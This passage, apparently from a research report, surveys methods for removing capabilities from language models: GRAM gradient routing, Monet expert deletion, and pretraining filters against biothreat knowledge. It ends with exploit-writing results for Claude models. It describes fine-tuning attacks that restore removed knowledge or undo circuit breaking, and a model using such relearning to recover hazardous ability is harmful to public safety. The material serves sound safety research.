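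The gradients offer some support for absorption. When Shilov and colleagues ran unlabelled Spanish through the trained model, the Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English did. In the general weights, the two languages produced gradients of more similar size. This evidence is only indirect, because the size of a gradient doesn't show what a weight would learn from it.

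Two programming languages have more in common than English and Spanish do. Biology is a closer parallel to a programming language because it overlaps with medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were likely to contain some biology too.

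At any given level of general performance, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more of the model's ability in neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but it slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%. Even the weak filter, which removed biology articles, left the model worse at predicting neighbouring subjects than the unfiltered baseline. Filtering can therefore harm the parent domain too, because the removed data would have helped with related material.

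In the relearning test, models held out longer when the method acted during pretraining. Trained on a mixture of biology and other articles, a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal activations, returned to the baseline's biology loss after 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model took 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models took 92 million each. The masked model started with slightly worse general performance, which could account for some of its resistance. In a comparison that corrected for this, its later recovery matched that of a weakly filtered model.

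### How GRAM works

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, extend this idea to several abilities in one model. Roland and colleagues give each feed-forward block a large core module and one small auxiliary module for each ability they want to control. If $h_{in}$ is the input to the block and $E_i$ is module $i$, the output is

$$h_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{in}).$$

The switch $m_i$ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. The core, $E_1$, is always on. The attention heads and embeddings are also shared and count as part of the core for training.

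Every training batch comes from a single dataset, which determines what runs and what learns.

**Core batches** contain general data. The core runs and learns on every core batch, and with probability $p_{cr}$, one randomly chosen auxiliary module does too. This prepares the core to work whether the modules are on or off.

**Auxiliary batches** contain data for one controlled ability, such as Lisp. On a Lisp batch, the core and the Lisp module make predictions together while the other modules stay off. The Lisp module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only with probability $p_{as}$.

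A third setting, $p_{af}$, determines how often training draws on each auxiliary dataset. After training, an operator removes the model's Lisp ability by setting the Lisp switch to zero. A switch can also take values between 0 and 1, and in Roland and colleagues' tests, raising it gradually restored the corresponding ability without noticeably changing performance on general data.

The setting $p_{as}$ controls the trade-off between transfer and separation. Roland and colleagues varied it in a small model trained on children's stories, with these average compute ratios:

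| How often the core learns from auxiliary data | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting the core learn from the auxiliary data improved everything the researchers wanted to keep, but deleting a module then left more of the unwanted ability behind. Intermediate values of $p_{as}$ changed the balance between transfer and separation but did not remove the tradeoff.

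The other probability, $p_{cr}$, also works best at moderate values. At 0, the core reached 0.98 by itself but only 0.87 with an auxiliary module turned on, because the modules had never trained on general stories. At 1, the core came to rely on the modules and fell to 0.79 without them.

### Results on children's stories

The main story experiment used two million short stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules and trained a GRAM model with 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them.

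They also tested MaxEnt, the unlearning method that makes a model uncertain on the forget set, and low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter is a small trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix, like the edits in SCALPEL. Here the frozen model was trained only on general stories, and each adapter added one topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
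|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering almost exactly, both before and after fine-tuning on 128 text sequences from each removed topic. MaxEnt's effect nearly disappeared after fine-tuning. The adapters' lower ratios on removed topics are less impressive because that model was also worse at general stories.

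The effect of removing a topic depended much more on the topic than on the choice between GRAM and filtering. Without any of the four topics, the filtered model still reached 0.90 on stories about bygone eras but only 0.64 on stories about deadlines, while GRAM reached 0.90 and 0.61. Other stories evidently teach most of what a model needs to predict a story set in the past. In one example, a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on. With the module off, the continuation was still coherent but had tiny robots working in the fields instead.

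### Lisp compared with virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity

The Lisp experiment used models with 800 million parameters and much more realistic data. The general data came to about 16 billion tokens: 13.4 billion of educational web text, 2.4 billion of code without Lisp, and 160 million from scientific papers. Roland and colleagues added about 40 million tokens each of Lisp, virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity. They chose Lisp to represent a niche or proprietary codebase. They sampled Lisp at four times its normal rate and the other three domains at three times theirs. The core learned from half of the auxiliary batches.

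Roland and colleagues' project page gives separate compute ratios for each domain. In the first and last columns below, only the virology module or adapter is on, so the other three domains count as removed.

| Domain | GRAM, only virology on | GRAM, all modules on | Filtered model, only virology adapter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| Lisp | 0.070 | 0.843 | 0.103 |
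| Nuclear physics | 0.650 | 0.963 | 0.601 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.760 | 0.949 | 0.723 |
| Virology | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.951 |

With its module off, GRAM predicted Lisp only as well as the baseline had after 7.0% of its training. The model that had never trained on Lisp files did about as poorly, matching the baseline at 10.3% of its training. The difference is within the margins of error.

Lisp was by far the most separable of the four domains by this measure. The table does not give virology's ratio with its module off, but the average across all configurations was 0.543. If the other domains' ratios stay roughly constant between configurations, that average implies about 0.69 for virology. The three scientific domains would then average about 0.70, ten times the ratio for Lisp.

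Much of the difference probably comes from the text itself. A virology paper is mostly ordinary scientific English, which the core learns from web pages and other papers. Roland and colleagues found in sample sentences that deleting a module mainly raised the loss on specialist words, such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly affected grammar. In a Lisp file, unfamiliar notation affects many more tokens. The low ratio for Lisp may therefore reflect its notation more than a lack of shared program logic.

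The size of the increase in loss is also uncertain, because it depends on $\alpha$. With the example curve above, where $\alpha$ is 0.1, a ratio of 0.07 corresponds to a loss 30% higher than the baseline's. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, the loss would be only 14% higher. Comparing ratios across domains therefore shows how much training the missing data was worth, but not how badly the models perform.

### Relearning the removed domains

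Fine-tuning restored only part of the removed abilities. The half-million-token sample that Roland and colleagues used for each removed domain was about 1.3% of its original training data. Averaged over all five configurations at 800 million parameters, the results were:

| Method | General data | Removed domains | Removed domains, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
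| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM recovered slightly more than the filtered models, which suggests that its core kept a little of what it learned from the auxiliary batches. These figures combine the domains, but they still limit how much Lisp could have recovered. With only virology on, the average for the other three domains rose from 0.494 to 0.613. Even if Lisp accounted for the whole increase, its ratio would have risen only from 0.07 to about 0.43.

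GRAM came close to models that had never trained on the data, which is a good result by the strictest standard of removal. The test was small, though, and Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover some of the missing ability with substantially more data or computation.

Adapters on a filtered model performed about as well as GRAM in this experiment. If Lisp files are reliably labeled, a developer can therefore isolate Lisp without gradient routing by leaving it out of pretraining and adding it back through an adapter. GRAM was better at combining several abilities. With all four adapters on, the adapted model's general ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.76, while GRAM's fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

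### When half the labels are missing

GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the data and trained models with 400 million parameters. The filtered model trained on every unlabelled text as general data, including many texts it was supposed to exclude. For unlabelled batches, GRAM turned on every module and updated all the weights.

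After the researchers deleted its auxiliary modules, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed domains, compared with 0.85 for filtering and for adapters. They attribute the lower ratio to absorption. Labelled Lisp makes the Lisp module useful for predicting Lisp, so the module also takes up much of what the network learns from unlabelled Lisp.

After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, while Roland and colleagues report 0.85 for filtering and 0.86 for adapters. GRAM still did better, but its lead over filtering shrank from 0.25 to 0.09. Some of the ability evidently remained in the core, or in a form the core could quickly use. The missing labels were also random, whereas in practice a classifier is more likely to miss unusual cases, such as a few lines of Lisp inside an essay. Those cases may be less similar to the labelled examples that shaped the module.

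### Larger models

Removal was more effective in larger models, as measured by the compute ratio. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and increased the data in proportion. All of these models kept virology and had Lisp, nuclear physics and cybersecurity removed, although the researchers' blog post describes the widening gap as one in virology. The table gives the average ratios for the removed domains.

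| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The paper suggests that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text. Larger models have already learned those features, so more of their improvement in a specialist domain comes from that domain's own data. Without that data, a larger model therefore falls further behind its baseline than a small model does.

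The trend is probably weak evidence about Lisp. At 800 million parameters, GRAM's ratio for Lisp was already 0.07, so even a fall to zero would have lowered the three-domain average by only about 0.02. The average fell by 0.07 between 800 million and 5 billion parameters, so most of the drop must have come from nuclear physics and cybersecurity.

The design of the test also accounts for part of the improvement after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning sample stayed at about half a million tokens, while the original data for each domain grew from about 2.4 million to nearly 250 million. The sample was therefore equal to more than a fifth of a domain's data for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. The results for the two largest sizes come from one run each. Roland and colleagues also caution that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms, even though they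 are further behind their own baselines.

### From Lisp to Python

Lisp is an easy case because it made up less than 2% of the code in these experiments and its notation is unlike that of most common languages. Leaving it out therefore removes little data that would help a model learn other languages. Python is far more common, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that leaving it out could make a model worse at Java, much as filtering out biology made models worse at medicine. GRAM could let the core learn from some Python batches to limit the damage, but the story experiments suggest that more Python ability would then survive the deletion.

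The Lisp experiment also doesn't show directly that other programming languages were unharmed. The ratio for general data combines code with web text and papers, and only about 15% of the tokens were code. A small loss of ability in the languages closest to Lisp would barely change that average. Measuring each language separately would show whether any loss was concentrated in a few of them.

A test on Java and C# would be more demanding, because each could teach a model much of the other's syntax. If the overlap is strong enough, even filtering offers a poor trade-off, and a method that imitates filtering can't do better when the labels are complete. Cloud and colleagues similarly claim that gradient routing may allow a better compromise between entangled abilities, not that it avoids the conflict between them.

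All the Lisp figures are based on loss, so they don't show whether the models can write working programs. Roland and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, and they say this training could either strengthen or weaken the separation. It could, for instance, teach the core to solve programming problems in ways that transfer to Lisp.

A model could also learn a missing language from its prompt. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the announcement by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that it would, because supplying the knowledge takes extra computation and a developer can monitor what users put in the prompt. One could test this for Lisp by giving the model a manual and an interpreter and counting how many problems it solves with the module off. The agents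 that wrote Brainfuck through Python suggest that a strong model might solve many of them.

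## Models built from separate experts

In GRAM, developers decide in advance which module will learn Lisp. Many language models contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and training determines which text each expert handles. In standard models, the experts don't seem to divide text neatly by subject. If they did, a developer could remove Python by switching off the Python experts. An experimental design called Monet comes much closer to that division. Deleting less than 4% of its experts removed nearly all of its measured Python ability and did little measured harm to its ability in five other languages.

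### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's single feed-forward block with many experts, usually small feed-forward blocks themselves, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router has one vector $w_i$ for each expert $i$. Given a token's vector $x$, it computes the scores $w_i \cdot x$, keeps the set $K$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

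$$g_i = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot x}}{\sum_{j \in K} e^{w_j \cdot x}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i \in K} g_i\, E_i(x).$$

If $k$ is 2 and the two best scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the model does not run the other experts. It can therefore use far fewer parameters on each token than it contains, which saves computation. Some designs also include shared experts that process every token. *OTCE* (2024) describes this feature of DeepSeekMoE, where the shared experts are meant to hold common knowledge so that the others don't each have to learn it.

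Training adjusts the router and the experts together to lower the loss, usually with a penalty for using some experts much more than others. Neither the loss nor the penalty requires experts to specialize by subject. A router could send every token of a Python file to the same expert, in which case switching off that expert would remove Python. But it could also send closing brackets to one expert whatever the language, and switching off that expert would not remove any particular language.

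### What learned routers respond to

Earlier studies appear to disagree about whether experts specialise, but their findings can both be true. Roland and colleagues cite Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) for the finding that standard models concentrate their routing on few experts, so a developer can fine-tune only the experts relevant to a task. They also cite Xue and colleagues (2024), who built the open model OpenMoE, for the finding that learned routers don't reliably separate domains. If one expert receives 30% of Python tokens and 28% of Java tokens, a developer could sensibly fine-tune it for Python, but deleting it to remove Python would also affect Java.

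In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) looked for specialists in OLMoE, a standard mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters. They counted an expert as a specialist if its routing probability for one school subject was at least twice that for any other. No expert qualified in any of the 14 subjects. However, all the questions were in English and came from the same multiple-choice exam, so a router that responded mainly to wording or format would have given the same result. Programming languages differ more in their tokens, and Park and colleagues didn't test OLMoE for experts that specialize in them.

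More recent evidence suggests that the neurons inside experts are more specialised than the experts themselves. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from a model's neurons. Classifiers given only one neuron often scored near-perfectly on mixture-of-experts models but poorly on dense models, which needed more neurons to represent the same concept. The paper concludes that sparse routing reduces superposition. That should make it easier to remove a concept precisely, although a neuron that tracks the concept well isn't necessarily the only one that represents it.

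Encouraging separation during training doesn't guarantee specialisation. Roland and colleagues report that Golechha and colleagues (2025) added a training penalty that pushed a network towards clusters that don't interact, and that the circuits became smaller but no more specialised by task.

### Monet's 262,144 experts

Park and colleagues attribute OLMoE's lack of specialists to its small number of experts, each of which has to cover many unrelated concepts. Monet has 262,144 experts in every layer. To fit them in memory, Park and colleagues build each one from two interchangeable halves. In the simpler of their two designs, expert $(i, j)$ is

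$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, \sigma(U_i x + b^1_i) + b^2_j,$$

where $U_i$ is one of 512 input matrices and $V_j$ is one of 512 output matrices. The number of possible pairs is $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each input matrix feeds 16 neurons, so a layer has only 8,192 neurons in total, about as many as an ordinary feed-forward block in a model of that size.

The training objective has two extra terms for routing, one to encourage even use of the experts and the other to encourage confident routing of each token. The better of the two designs scored slightly lower on general ability than a Llama-style model of similar size trained on the same data. At 1.4 billion parameters, it averaged 47.8% on eight standard tests, compared with 48.4% for the Llama-style model.

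Some of Monet's experts seem to follow meaning, such as one that responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another that responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian". Others follow spelling. An expert that the paper lists under biology responds to "tortoise", but also to "tortilla", "tortured" and "couture". In a version of Monet trained on code, another expert responds to strings of text in several programming languages. A method for removing Python should keep experts like this one, because the model also uses them for other languages.

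### Deleting one programming language

Park and colleagues trained the code version, CodeMonet, on 100 billion tokens from about 86 programming languages. They then assigned experts to six languages by how unevenly the router used them, as they had for school subjects, and left the remaining experts in place as generalists. After deleting one language's experts, they tested the model in all six languages on MultiPL-E, the translated programming problems. The scores below are pass@100, the percentage of problems the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

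| Experts deleted | Number | Python | C++ | Java | JavaScript | Lua | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.6 | 27.4 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 17.0 | 28.2 |
| Python | 57,162 | 1.1 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 14.0 | 27.3 |
| C++ | 64,619 | 28.1 | 12.2 | 26.8 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 26.1 |
| Java | 81,945 | 26.3 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 31.4 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 21.3 | 15.6 | 25.1 |
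| Lua | 48,621 | 30.6 | 27.2 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 25.6 |
| PHP | 53,336 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 15.0 | 1.6 |

Each deletion harmed its target language most. None of the deletions in Yin and colleagues' Llama experiment did this. Removing the Python experts lowered the Python score by 30.6 points and the other five scores by an average of 1.1 points. The number of deleted experts can't explain the Python drop, because deleting three times as many experts for JavaScript barely changed the Python score.

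The removal was much less complete for C++, Java and JavaScript, which kept 45%, 29% and 70% of their original scores. This may be because the three languages have similar syntax and the selection rule keeps experts that they share. For example, if the router uses an expert with probability 0.03 on C++ and 0.02 on Java, the expert fails the twofold test and stays in place for both. The rule therefore protects similar languages but leaves part of the target language in the model. PHP also resembles C++ but almost disappeared, possibly because the dollar sign before every variable makes it easier for the router to recognise.

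The largest side effect came from deleting the Java experts, which lowered the Python score by 5.3 points, or about a sixth. Deleting the Python experts caused no similar drop in the Java score. Most other changes were only a point or two, equivalent to two or three problems.

### What the CodeMonet test can miss

Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds. This makes it a demanding test of whether Python ability was removed, since a score of 1.1% means that the model almost never succeeded even with 100 attempts. But a large loss of reliability in the other languages could barely show in the table. If the model used to solve a certain Java problem in half of its attempts and now solves it in 3% of them, its chance of at least one success in 100 is still $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%.

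The six languages were those in which CodeMonet performed best, and they don't include TypeScript, C# or C. An expert used equally for JavaScript and TypeScript would still count as a JavaScript specialist if it was used less than half as much for each of the other five languages. Deleting it might then badly harm the model's performance in TypeScript. Leaving out TypeScript could also be one reason the method found so many JavaScript experts.

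The examples of failed output suggest that CodeMonet lost its tendency to write Python more than its ability to program. Given a Python function header and a description, it continued one problem with a shell script that started a web server. On another, which asked for the length of a string, it wrote a C-style `main` function. On a third, it added a copyright notice. Prompts that included the first few lines of a correct solution would help show whether the model could continue in Python.

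Deleting an expert in Monet doesn't delete all its weights. Each expert combines two halves, and each half is shared by 512 experts. Removing expert $(32, 49)$ therefore blocks only that pairing, and both halves normally remain in use elsewhere. The model can lose one use of a group of neurons and keep the others, which may be why the cuts are so selective. The remaining weights might also let the model relearn the deleted ability quickly. Park and colleagues report no relearning test, so Monet can't be compared with GRAM or data filtering on resistance to relearning, the strictest standard of removal.

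### Programming languages compared with school subjects

Park and colleagues also removed school subjects from a 1.4-billion-parameter Monet trained on educational web text. They did the same with three other models and tested all four on the general-knowledge exam MMLU. Because no OLMoE expert had met the rule for specialists, they instead deleted the experts that most often received the highest routing score in a subject. They suppressed individual neurons in the Llama-style model. For Google's Gemma 2, they added sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activations as many separate features, and suppressed the features tied to a subject. These are the average drops in accuracy over the 14 subjects, in percentage points.

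| Model | Subject removed | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Llama-style model | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 with autoencoders | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Monet was the most selective. Gemma 2's losses came almost entirely from adding the autoencoders, which lowered scores by 3.9 points on average before the researchers suppressed any features.

Monet didn't lose much of any subject, though. The largest drop was 5.5 points in chemistry, and law lost only 0.8. The model had little knowledge to lose, since it averaged about 35% before any deletion, 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The average deletion removed about a quarter of that margin, while the programming deletions removed about 72% of the target language's score on average. Some of the subject figures are also very noisy. The engineering section has 145 questions, so its 4.1-point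 drop amounts to six answers.

CodeMonet's low Python score does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that programming languages are hard to tell apart inside a model. One syntax error makes a program fail, so the score could be low even if the deletion left a large shared store of program logic intact. In contrast, a model can sometimes answer a biology question from general knowledge or by eliminating implausible options.

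### DEMix and the need for shared parameters

Developers can also assign experts by label instead of using a router. *DEMix Layers* (2021) replaced every feed-forward block with a set of eight experts, one for each domain in the training data. Text from one domain trains only that domain's expert in each layer and the parts that all domains share, such as the attention heads. Developers can then easily switch off a domain, because the labels identify its experts.

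When Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on their set of children's stories, its compute ratio was 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for GRAM. Its ratio on the removed topics was 0.26, no worse than on the retained ones. Fine-tuning raised the ratio on the removed topics only to 0.30, but this is weak evidence that the removal resists fine-tuning, because the model had learned so poorly overall.

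Roland and colleagues blame DEMix's lack of a common core. Every DEMix expert has to learn basic grammar and storytelling separately, and an expert for one of 48 topics sees only about 2% of the stories if the topics are equally common. GRAM's core learns those basics once for all the modules. In a further GRAM experiment that supports this explanation, they divided a fifth of the training data among 20 topics instead of four. Each module got only about 1% of the total, but performance on retained topics stayed near the baseline.

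A shortage of data can't explain DEMix's poor score on general stories, because the general expert trained on 44 of the 48 topics. The experts were all the same size, which may have left the general one with too little capacity, or the training settings may not have suited DEMix. The test was also small, and Roland and colleagues left DEMix out of their larger experiments. The gap is smaller when measured in loss. On the example learning curve used for Lisp, a ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a loss only about 15% above the baseline's.

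The DEMix paper's early experiments seem to conflict with this finding. Alternating expert layers with shared ones made performance within each domain worse, and the paper suggests that shared layers may act as a bottleneck when domains are very different. However, the two findings concern different kinds of sharing. In the alternating design, a shared layer replaces the experts at that depth, so no domain has an expert's help there. GRAM's core works beside the modules in the same layer, and a module can correct or add to what the core computes. GRAM's arrangement looks better suited to Python and Java, which have more in common than most pairs of domains, because the core can hold the program logic and each module can hold one language's syntax and libraries.

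## Consequences for controlling dual-use capabilities

Two of the abilities that worry AI developers most are helping someone make a biological weapon and breaking into computers. Each belongs to a broader field with mostly good uses. Leaving documents out of the training data works fairly well to keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. It looks less promising for hacking, because models get better at hacking as they get better at programming. Developers have relied mainly on restricting who can use a model's hacking skills.

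### Facts in documents and skills that generalise

Some dangerous facts are hard for a model to learn except by reading them, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus began to spread through the air. Relatively few documents contain such facts, so a developer can try to find those documents and remove them from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suspect that filtering works for such precise knowledge but not for propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text. They point to two studies in which filtering out toxic and other harmful text sometimes made models easier to attack.

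Hacking is a skill, rather than a set of facts or a propensity. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner never allowed. To write one, a model has to read unfamiliar code, find an error in how it handles memory, work out what an attacker could do with that error, and then write and debug a program that does it. Programmers do much of this too when they fix bugs. Exploits are written in ordinary languages such as C and JavaScript, so there is no special notation to leave out of training.

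Knowing a programming language takes both facts and skill. Its keywords and library names are facts found mainly in its own files, while program logic is a skill a model can also learn from other languages, which helped Qwen learn Gleam so quickly. Removing a language is therefore like removing virology if we measure what the model can do unaided, but more like removing hacking if we measure how easily the model regains the ability.

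Hacking should be harder to separate from programming than Python is, because less of the ability is specific to hacking. Consistent with this, Roland and colleagues found that switching off a GRAM module removed far less of the model's ability in cybersecurity than in Lisp, though the ordinary English in security writing probably explains part of the difference.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

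O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack biothreat proxy knowledge, their term for facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They measured this knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, the question set that RMU's developers introduced.

Their filter used a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. The strong version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version added a small classifier in the final phase of training, when the data included more scientific text. This version kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless, so it removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase instead of 9.36%. Running the classifier took less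 than 1% of the computation used for training.

The standard questions are a poor test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they hid the choices and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above one treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text.

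Filtering had a clearer advantage when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted topics, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than the models treated with circuit breaking. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not bring back the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

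Attacking the filtered biology models took more than twice as many tokens as teaching Qwen Gleam, and achieved less. The comparison is loose, since Qwen was a larger model and the tests were different. But the result is what one would expect if Gleam is mostly a new way to express skills Qwen already had, while each fact about a virus has to be learned separately. Resistance to relearning in biology may therefore be a poor guide to how long a skill would stay removed.

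The attack was also small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Data would be much less of an obstacle to restoring a programming language or hacking skill, because Python files are free and projects such as Chromium and the Linux kernel publish reports of their past flaws.

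### What filtering costs neighbouring subjects

O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in abilities unrelated to biology. That is reassuring about prose or history, but the subjects most at risk are those closest to the knowledge being removed. A filter that reacts to words such as "pathogen" will also remove some ordinary medical text, and the researchers say they deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

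Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this trade-off directly in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models, one on all the data and one on the filtered data, and varied the score at which they removed a document. When the filter removed too much, the main loss was in harmless chemistry and biology, much as filtering out biology articles made Shilov and colleagues' model worse at medicine.

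At the threshold the researchers chose, filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% and caused no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code, mathematics or prose. The model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and O'Brien and colleagues' finding about the longest answer suggests that some of its margin may not have been knowledge at all. The result shows that a mild filter can cause almost no loss of other abilities, but it doesn't show that the same would be true of a thorough filter.

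Labelling the data was also harder than it is for programming languages. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents, and a large model that followed written instructions did best. When they added that model as a second check on real training data, the filter slightly increased performance on the harmful questions. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

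Developers could refine this approach by filtering smaller pieces of text, an idea discussed in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). In principle, they could then keep a medical paper and leave out only its hazardous passages. This would help less with hacking, because an exploit may contain no passage that looks very different from ordinary code.

### Information supplied in the prompt

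A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

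How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper for a model could also read it without the model. But an expert's explanation may greatly help someone who can't understand the paper, and a filtered model with strong general reasoning might provide one. Multiple-choice questions about a single abstract are too simple to measure that kind of help.

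A model that can run code can also make up for missing knowledge, as GPT-5.4 did when it generated Brainfuck programs from Python. Hackers' tools usually include a way to run code, so a model with weak knowledge of exploits could test its guesses against the target software, whereas testing a guess in biology takes a laboratory.

### Hacking skill in models not trained for it

In 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mostly because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and chain them together.

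Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview to hack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If so, the developers had no hacking dataset to leave out, although the model presumably learned something about security from ordinary web text and code.

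When Anthropic later released Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The announcement doesn't describe the method or give its measured effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's evaluations, summarises its cyber ability as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was clearly better at software engineering, so the effort may have partly succeeded. However, Anthropic did not publish results for a version trained without the effort, so the lack of improvement in cyber ability could be a coincidence.

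*Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that Anthropic intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 was still much better at them than Opus 4.8. The table combines results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and includes the more restricted Mythos 5 for comparison. Anthropic switched off the safeguards for these tests, so the figures reflect what the models can do without them.

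| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects: targets with at least a crash found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source projects: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
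| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The share of attempts that produced a complete Firefox exploit rose sixfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, even though neither model was deliberately trained on cyber tasks. This is the strongest sign in these figures that hacking skill increases with general ability. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly defended company networks.

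The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that the ability to write exploits may be separable from general coding ability. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which resembles ordinary debugging, but clearly worse at turning them into complete exploits. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes part of this gap to Opus 5's lack of cyber training. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, so training data alone can't explain the gap.

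Avoiding cyber tasks is also a much weaker measure than filtering. A developer can leave out hacking exercises and still pretrain a model on security blogs, published exploits and reports of past flaws. Anthropic's statements don't show what would happen if all of that text were missing. A fair test would train two otherwise identical models, one without the security text, and compare how well they write exploits and fix bugs.

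### One model with two sets of safeguards

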